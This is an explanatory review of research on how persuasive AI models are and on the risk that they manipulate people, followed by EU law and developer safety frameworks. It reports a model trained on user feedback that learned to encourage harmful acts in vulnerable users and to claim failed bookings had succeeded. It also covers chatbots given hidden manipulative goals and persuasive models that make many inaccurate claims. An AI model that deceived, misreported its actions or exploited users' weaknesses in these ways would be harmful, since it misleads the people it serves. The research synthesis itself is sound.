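*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 written debates involving 900 people in the United States. Each debate took about ten minutes and concerned one of 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents of each kind received information on the other debater's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

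Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of opponent changed the odds of a participant ending up closer to the opponent's view, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
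| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

If 30% of people agreed with a human opponent after a debate, an 81.2% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 44%.

GPT-4 clearly did better than human opponents when it had personal data, but not clearly better when it lacked them. This doesn't show that the data made the difference, because the relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without them, and the intervals for those two conditions overlap widely. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, concluded from an early version of the results that the data did make the difference.

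The original paper reported a significant difference between the two (p = 0.04). In September 2026 the researchers withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). With only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, the experiment was too small to show whether personal data gives a large benefit or none at all.

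### Tailored messages and generic ones

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested single messages instead of debates. GPT-4 wrote texts of about 200 words on four US policy issues for participants recruited online. Some read a generic message, some read one tailored to between one and nine of their own demographic and political details, and others read one tailored to false details. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support for its position, compared with a control group.

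| Message | Average of four issues | Support for NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 | 8.37 |
| Tailored to the reader's real details | 4.83 | 5.62 |
| Tailored to false details | 3.12 | 0.96 |

Tailored messages did slightly worse than generic ones on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.226). The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the effect of tailoring. Each additional detail used in tailoring added 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.20).

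In the NATO column, whether personalisation seems to help depends on the comparison. Messages based on real details beat those based on false details by 4.7 points but trailed the generic message by 2.8 points. Tailoring apparently made GPT-4's messages less persuasive, especially when the details were false.

Some studies that report an advantage for personalised advertising compare matched ads only with unmatched ones. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, for example, compares political ads that match a reader's personality with ads that don't. A matched ad can be more persuasive than an unmatched one without being more persuasive than the best ad written for everyone.

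It also matters which outcome a study measures. According to the same paper, an earlier study found that people judged ads tailored to their personality to be more persuasive than other ads, but judging an ad persuasive is not the same as changing one's opinion. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, called the early evidence fragmented. They cite a study by Matz and colleagues, which found that personalised messages written by ChatGPT were significantly more influential across several subjects, and *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), which found only a slight advantage for tailored ads.

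Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest argument on an issue may simply be the same for most people. GPT-4's assumptions about what, say, an older Democrat believes may also have been mistaken or stereotyped. Demographic details are a weak guide to individuals, since they barely improved Park and colleagues' simulations of survey respondents. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with two critics that their result doesn't show AI personalisation to be ineffective in general, because they had tested only one model with one set of instructions.

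### Nearly 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, with more models and richer data. Its three experiments included 76,977 adults in the UK. Most participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

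The researchers supplied personal data in three ways. In the first experiment, the model's instructions included the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. In the second, the researchers also trained models on conversations paired with such explanations and nine further details, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. In the second and third experiments, a separate program used the same information to choose among the model's possible replies.

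Across all three methods, personal data increased persuasion by 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method gained more than 1 point in any experiment. The effect is very probably real, but it is only about a twentieth of the average conversation's effect, which was 9.4 points.

| Study | What the AI knew in advance | Format | Gain over the same model without the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Ten-minute debate | +48.7% in odds (−2.9% to +127.6%) |
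| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | One message | −1.4 points (about −3.6 to +0.8) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Stated opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine further details | Conversation | +0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |

These results conflict less than their headlines suggest. A gain of half a point would fit within the intervals of both smaller studies. The most striking claim for personalisation, Salvi and colleagues' 81.2%, comes from comparing GPT-4 given personal data with a human opponent, so it combines the effects of the data and the model.

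Including people's own reasons in the AI's instructions still added less than a point, although those reasons should be more useful than age or party because the AI can answer them directly. One possible explanation is that people state their reasons during the conversation anyway, so a model that wasn't given them beforehand soon has the same information.

Salvi and colleagues' debates left less room for this, because the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. Knowing which argument to choose may help an AI more when it has so little space than when it can write several paragraphs and include most of the good arguments. The researchers suspect that the personal data changed which issues GPT-4 raised, since its writing style was much the same with and without the data. No experiment has varied both message length and personal data to test whether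 the data help more when messages are short.

Newer models might also make better use of personal data. GPT-4 wrote the arguments in both smaller studies, and the newest models in the large one date from early 2025. None of these experiments gave an AI personal data as detailed as the interviews that helped Claude Opus 5.5 predict people's survey answers.

### Adapting to the listener or giving more information

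Conversation made a larger difference than personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to the AI. GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed message, and GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points (52%) more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, had found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

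An AI in conversation can answer a particular person's objections, so its advantage over a fixed message could come from what it infers about that person as they talk. But a conversation also holds people's attention for longer and gives them more information than a 200-word message can.

The instructions that worked best support the second explanation. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Another set used deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. This technique relies more than most on learning about the person, and it did worse than the basic instruction.

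The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The AI was more persuasive under instructions that produced more of these claims, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. At that rate, one or two extra claims would match the whole benefit of personal data.

At the same rate, the 2.94-point advantage of conversation would require about ten additional claims, but the average conversation in the study contained only 5.6. This comparison is rough, because GPT-4o's conversations may have contained more claims than average and the effect of each claim may vary. Still, something other than information probably contributes to the advantage, and responding to what people say is an obvious candidate.

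Another of the experiments supports this. The researchers trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the AI generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open-weight models 2.32 points more persuasive. These models also made 1.15 more claims per conversation, but at 0.30 points per claim, that would explain only about 0.35 points of the gain. Commercial models such as GPT-4.5 gained less, 0.63 points on average.

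The program that chose the replies had learned from thousands of strangers which replies tend to work at a given stage of a conversation, so it was a population model of persuasion. Giving it the listener's personal details added less than a point. To isolate the effect of adapting to one person, researchers could send some listeners replies the AI had written for someone else in an equally long conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues did not try this.

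### Against expert persuaders

Until recently, it was unclear whether AI persuaded people better than humans do, whether or not it had personal data about them. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between language models and people (0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.53).

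A study with newer models and stronger human opponents found a large difference. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners in the UK. The human persuaders included competitive debaters (four of them world champions), professional fundraisers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

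In the first three experiments, listeners discussed one of ten policy issues by text with a person or an AI, without learning which it was. Each conversation's effect is the change in listeners' agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with the change after a nonpolitical chat.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
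| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The AI systems built this lead without personal data about the listener. The paper describes none among their inputs, and the systems were instructed to rely on providing information. The debaters had about eight hours of paid time to research the issues. When 43 of them came back for two coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

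The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited one version of the AI to similarly short messages and similar delays, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

The slowed AI could still read everything the listener wrote and adapt to it. If its lead had come from understanding listeners better than the debaters did, it should have kept some of that lead. The results instead suggest that the lead came from how much information the AI could deliver. The normal AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the slowed AI still kept about 70% of its effect,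 so speed explains its lead over people better than it explains why it was persuasive at all.

Human persuaders who tried to build on what they learned about the listener didn't do better either. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or attentive questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

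Making many claims may even be a substitute for knowing the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the more claims an AI makes, the more likely it is to include one to which a particular person is receptive. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each claim has a 5% chance of changing a given listener's mind. The chance of including at least one that would do so is 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. A persuader who knew the listener well could pick the right claim immediately, but one who can make 37 claims in a few minutes has much less need for that knowledge.

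The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved people by 15.9 points, but 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The inaccuracy didn't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without persuading people more. The inaccuracies seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

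### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades within months. In the 2025 study, participants who had talked to GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of the initial effect a month later. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the listeners again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

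The AI's lead over people therefore shrank to 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. This effect is small, but it came from a conversation of about 14 minutes, and few political messages have any detectable effect after ten months. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen it, but researchers haven't yet tested that over ten months.

### From opinions to money and bargains

Earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at prompting political action. Their fourth experiment therefore measured actions. They gave each listener a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 fundraisers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The researchers told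 the AI to explain what individual donations achieve.

The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a control conversation (interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). With 2,888 listeners, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but it had disappeared four and a half months later, when the researchers offered the same people another £1. The sums were also small, and listeners were giving away money they had just received.

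In a dispute or negotiation, unlike in either experiment, the other side has something to lose by giving way. A listener who moves ten points on a survey about housing policy loses nothing, but tenants who accept a rent increase pay more every month, so they have reason to resist, check claims and ask for advice. Even a mildly adversarial setting can make people harder to persuade. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants had to argue against their opponent and tended to end up more convinced of their assigned side, except when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data.

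The human persuaders in the 2026 study also did not include experienced salespeople or negotiators, who Hackenburg and colleagues say might do better. The researchers add that persuasion may work differently face to face, or between people who know and trust each other.

A negotiator can also gain without persuading anyone, as CICERO apparently did when it won at Diplomacy while changing few of its opponents' planned moves. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £10,000 for a car and the seller would accept £8,000. A seller who knows the buyer's limit can hold out for £9,900 without changing the buyer's opinion of the car, whereas improving that opinion might not lead to a higher offer.

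Facts about a person may therefore help an AI more in a negotiation than in a political conversation. But those facts are hard to get, because people have reason to hide their limits, and Park and colleagues' interviews did not help a model predict how people divide money. The persuasion experiments can't show how much an AI would gain from knowing a person's limit, because their listeners had none.

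## What does this imply for the risk of manipulation?

A car seller who holds out for a price just below the buyer's limit is winning by better play, because the buyer still knows the facts and can walk away. Showing the buyer a genuine service history is honest persuasion, because the buyer can check it and decide how much it matters. Inventing a rival buyer who will arrive within the hour is manipulation, because it uses a lie to rush the buyer into a decision.

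Manipulation here means influencing people by getting around or weakening their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. This follows the definition in the Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which includes deception but excludes coercion, which restricts what a person can choose. The paper also requires manipulation to be deliberate. Intent is hard to establish in an AI system, so here the term applies whenever a system's instructions or training push it towards this kind of influence.

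A poker bluff also misleads, but the players have agreed to rules that allow bluffing, and they don't treat an opponent's bet as advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a loan or a medicine hasn't agreed to be misled.

### Shared weaknesses and personal ones

An AI could manipulate people by exploiting weaknesses that most of them share, such as a tendency to decide badly when time seems short. It would need a population model to do this, but no personal data about its targets. The manipulation works only if the weakness is common, the AI can learn about it from other people's behaviour, and the targets don't learn to resist.

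An AI could instead exploit a weakness particular to one person, such as a recent bereavement or a dependence on the chatbot's approval. It would have to recognise the weakness, and exploiting it would have to work better than the best general approach. If it misread the person, the attempt could fail or be noticed, much as a wrong guess about a poker opponent costs money.

| | Shared weaknesses | Personal weaknesses |
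|---|---|---|
| Data | How many other people behave | Facts about the target, from a file or from the conversation |
| Contact | One short encounter may be enough | Long enough to find the weakness, unless a file reveals it |
| Scale | Usually many people, because few will respond | A few people, if each can lose a lot |

If a general trick changes one decision in 1,000, a system that uses it once on each of ten million people will change about 10,000 decisions. A system that talks 20 people into handing over their savings may also do serious harm, even if researchers see no change in the averages they measure.

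### Steering people with a model of strangers

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that steered people they had no records of. For each of three tasks, they trained a neural network on the records of earlier participants to predict people's choices. They then used this network as a simulated person to train a second program, the adversary, which was rewarded when the simulated person behaved as the researchers wanted. Finally, they let the adversary control the task for new participants.

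In the first task, participants chose repeatedly between two squares and saw after each choice whether it had earned a reward. The adversary decided in advance which squares would give a reward in each round. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so neither was better overall.

The adversary succeeded by controlling which rewards people saw. In simulations, it began by rewarding the target square, then assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which the person was unlikely to choose it. Some simulated people tried the other square once, got nothing and went back to the target. When they went back, the adversary placed a reward on the square they had just left.

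The second task tested self-control. Participants pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people did not become alert.

In the third task, participants received 20 units in each of ten rounds and chose how much to invest with a partner, played by the adversary. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply later and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to equalise earnings, returned about a third when someone invested 10 units, which left both players with 20.

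| Task | People who supplied training data | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target 70% of the time (even choice would be 50%) |
| Holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Investment, selfish partner | 232 | 209 | Partner earned more than one that repaid at random |
| Investment, fair partner | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with a random partner |

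An adversary needs a model that fits people in particular. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. Against the network that imitated people, this adversary raised the target's share to only 58%, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on human data.

The adversaries in the first and third tasks combined a population model with in-encounter inference, since they tracked each participant's choices. The adversary in the second task had no information about the individual but still caused 2.2 extra errors per person, an increase of about 23%. The tasks are too different to show how much the tracking added.

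These experiments show that an adversary can steer people using only the regularities they share, at least in a simple task that the adversary controls. Participants played for cents and had no other source of information. The networks had learned only from people who had not faced an adversary, and Dezfouli and colleagues warn that the predictions of such networks may fail in unfamiliar conditions. The adversary in the first task did somewhat worse with real people (70%) than in simulation (76%).

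### A chatbot with a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation in ordinary conversation, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to move money into the riskier of two funds. The researchers told one version to use specific manipulative tactics. They gave another the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

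The researchers used a language model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other. But the instruction to manipulate didn't reliably make the model more effective. On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and the two versions didn't differ significantly. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a view people already held, but not significantly better at reversing one or at getting people to stake a real bonus. In the health task, it reversed more preferences than the other version.

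The experiment varied the model's instructions, not what it knew about each person, so its results are mainly evidence about weaknesses that people share. The experiment also suggests a limit on how widely people share these weaknesses, because results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A system that learned its population model from Americans may therefore have to learn a new one elsewhere.

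Changed minds are also an imperfect measure of manipulation, because sound arguments may have persuaded some participants. For ethical reasons, the researchers could not test whether the model would lead people into serious harm.

### Training that singles out vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how a system might come to exploit personal weaknesses without anyone planning it. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again.

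In one setting, users told the chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs again. Some users, whom the researchers described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them. The rest, described as independent, preferred responsible advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage them and to advise everyone else responsibly. It still did so when the descriptions no longer called them gullible.

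The model learned from many conversations which kind of user rewards encouragement, and recognised such users from the background information it had at the time. It kept no records of individual users. Exploiting a personal weakness therefore doesn't require a model of the individual. General knowledge about types of people and enough context to tell them apart may be sufficient.

Ordinary testing can easily miss this. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who samples 50 users at random has a 36% chance of meeting none of them ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). When 2% of users were vulnerable, Williams and colleagues' trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

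The remedies they tried had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In a booking task, though, the chatbot trained without this filter learned to claim that it had made bookings when the booking tool had failed, while the one trained with the filter no longer lied but learned to talk users out of booking.

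All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided how they would rate harmful answers. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but it did not measure how common they are. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns, and an attempt to train over ten steps was too unstable to be informative.

Williams and colleagues also point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit individually than users, because the model usually has no information about them. Training on annotators' ratings can reward only tactics that work on average, by exploiting weaknesses that annotators share. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which real people gave the feedback and the model learned to convince them that wrong answers were right.

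### Does the evidence from games carry over?

An AI trying to manipulate people, for example to change their votes, needs evidence about them because it has no fixed rules from which to calculate what will work. Pluribus beat professional poker players with no model of them, but poker does have fixed rules, and one player's loss goes to the others, so Pluribus could profit from mistakes without foreseeing them. In a negotiation, by contrast, someone who feels cornered can leave, ask a friend or refuse to deal.

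A few real situations resemble poker. In short-term trading, for example, a program may profit from careless traders without knowing anything about them. This might be unfair, but it is better play under the definition used here, and rules against manipulation would not stop it.

Diplomacy is a closer comparison, because CICERO needed other players' cooperation. It did well with only a model of the player population and what it read in each conversation. But the league hid usernames, so players CICERO had let down could not recognise it in the next game. In business or politics, people remember who misled them and warn others. CICERO's results may therefore overstate how long a general approach would keep working on the same people.

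In other ways, Diplomacy may understate the risk. Its players expect betrayal and check messages for it, while people who ask an assistant about their health often trust the answer. CICERO also started with no knowledge of the individual players, whereas an assistant with memory could learn about a user over months.

A broader objection is that people are predictable only to the extent that they do not adapt. Someone who favours rock loses to paper only until they notice, and a well-publicised scam finds fewer victims. How much protection this gives depends on how easily people notice. Suppose a trick works on an unsuspecting person with probability $q$ at each attempt, and after each attempt the person sees through it for good with probability $d$. They are still unsuspecting at attempt $k$ with probability $(1-d)^{k-1}$, so if the attempts continue, the expected number of successes is

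$$q\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-d)^{k-1} = \frac{q}{d}.$$

Suppose an AI repeats a trick on each person until they spot it, and the trick works one time in five. If people have an even chance of spotting it each time, it succeeds an average of 0.4 times per person. If they have only a one-in-50 chance, the average rises to ten.

The most worrying cases are therefore those where people get little feedback. Dezfouli and colleagues' participants rarely saw the rewards that the adversary hid, so they had little reason to suspect anything. Users of Williams and colleagues' booking assistant would eventually have discovered a false booking, but might never have realised that the assistant had talked them out of a trip. Knowing about a tactic doesn't always protect people either. In research on political ads matched to readers' personalities, warning people did not eliminate the ads' advantage.

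The system may adapt too. Each defence of KataGo eventually failed against a newly trained attacker, and a developer or criminal could likewise retrain a system on people's latest behaviour. But people can stop playing, an advantage that KataGo lacked.

### Which safeguards address which route?

Limits on personal data, such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, mainly hinder systems that look for personal weaknesses in stored files. They do little about shared weaknesses, because developers can learn those from volunteers. Dezfouli and colleagues needed fewer than 800 people per task to do this. The limits also don't stop a chatbot from using what someone has just told it. Restricting what a chatbot remembers between conversations would make it start again each time, but it could still recognise a type of user from a few messages.

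Withholding personal data from an AI may make little difference for most people, since such data added less than half a point to the average effect in the largest persuasion experiment. Withholding it matters more for people whose data reveal something unusual, such as an addiction or a debt.

*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act covers both routes, because its ban on manipulative techniques applies whether or not a system uses personal data. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts important damage to physical health, psychological health or finances as significant harm.

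The ban applies to techniques that have the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. On that reading, the ban would cover harmful behaviour that emerged from training, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, though a company might argue that the word "purposefully" in its wording excludes unintended manipulation.

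Proving the effect could be hard when a system exploits shared weaknesses. If 30% of people buy a product without the system and 36% buy it after talking to the system, the system caused about one in six of the purchases in the second group, but nobody can tell which ones. The Act counts harm to a group, so this kind of comparison might be enough if the harm is significant.

A separate provision bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but a summary by the company Modulos lists only those due to age, disability or socio-economic situation, not gullibility or attachment to a chatbot. Users like those Williams and colleagues' model singled out would probably have to rely on the general ban on manipulative techniques.

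According to a guide to *Chapter II* of the AI Act, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and a person's consent does not make such a practice lawful. Legislators revised the Act in 2026, but the new prohibitions concern sexual imagery and don't extend the rules on manipulation. They take effect on 2 December, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

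Some developers also set their own thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, if this can reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Before releasing a model that reaches this level, the company requires internal approval and a safety case, which is a documented argument that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. It recommends only moderate security against theft of the model, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

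This threshold fits shared weaknesses better than personal ones. Google DeepMind classifies manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses a model to cause harm, but Williams and colleagues' chatbot became harmful because of its training. A model that harms 2% of users might also look safe in a study that compares group averages, as Akbulut and colleagues' does. Testing the model with users who differ in age, dependence or distress would be more likely to expose the problem.

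OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models, once treated persuasion as one of the main risks. The original threshold for "critical" persuasion risk, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, required content able to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their interests. The company removed the category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says it will instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

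Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasons for the change unconvincing, and a critic told Fortune (2025) that it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune that terms of service could reasonably deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to test for before release and less clearly defined than help with chemical weapons. Akbulut and colleagues show that developers can run such tests, though only with low stakes.

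OpenAI's position has since shifted, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, for cybersecurity reasons.

Rules for model behaviour could address both routes if models followed them, since a model that refuses to manipulate anyone won't do it with or without personal data. But compliance varies. The research organisation FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people of conspiracy theories and other extreme claims. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always tried when the topic was controversial or conspiratorial. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* later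 found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and Google's had become worse.

In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its rules for model behaviour around five values, including honesty and human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that under these rules models should help users make their own decisions, and that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully follow the rules.
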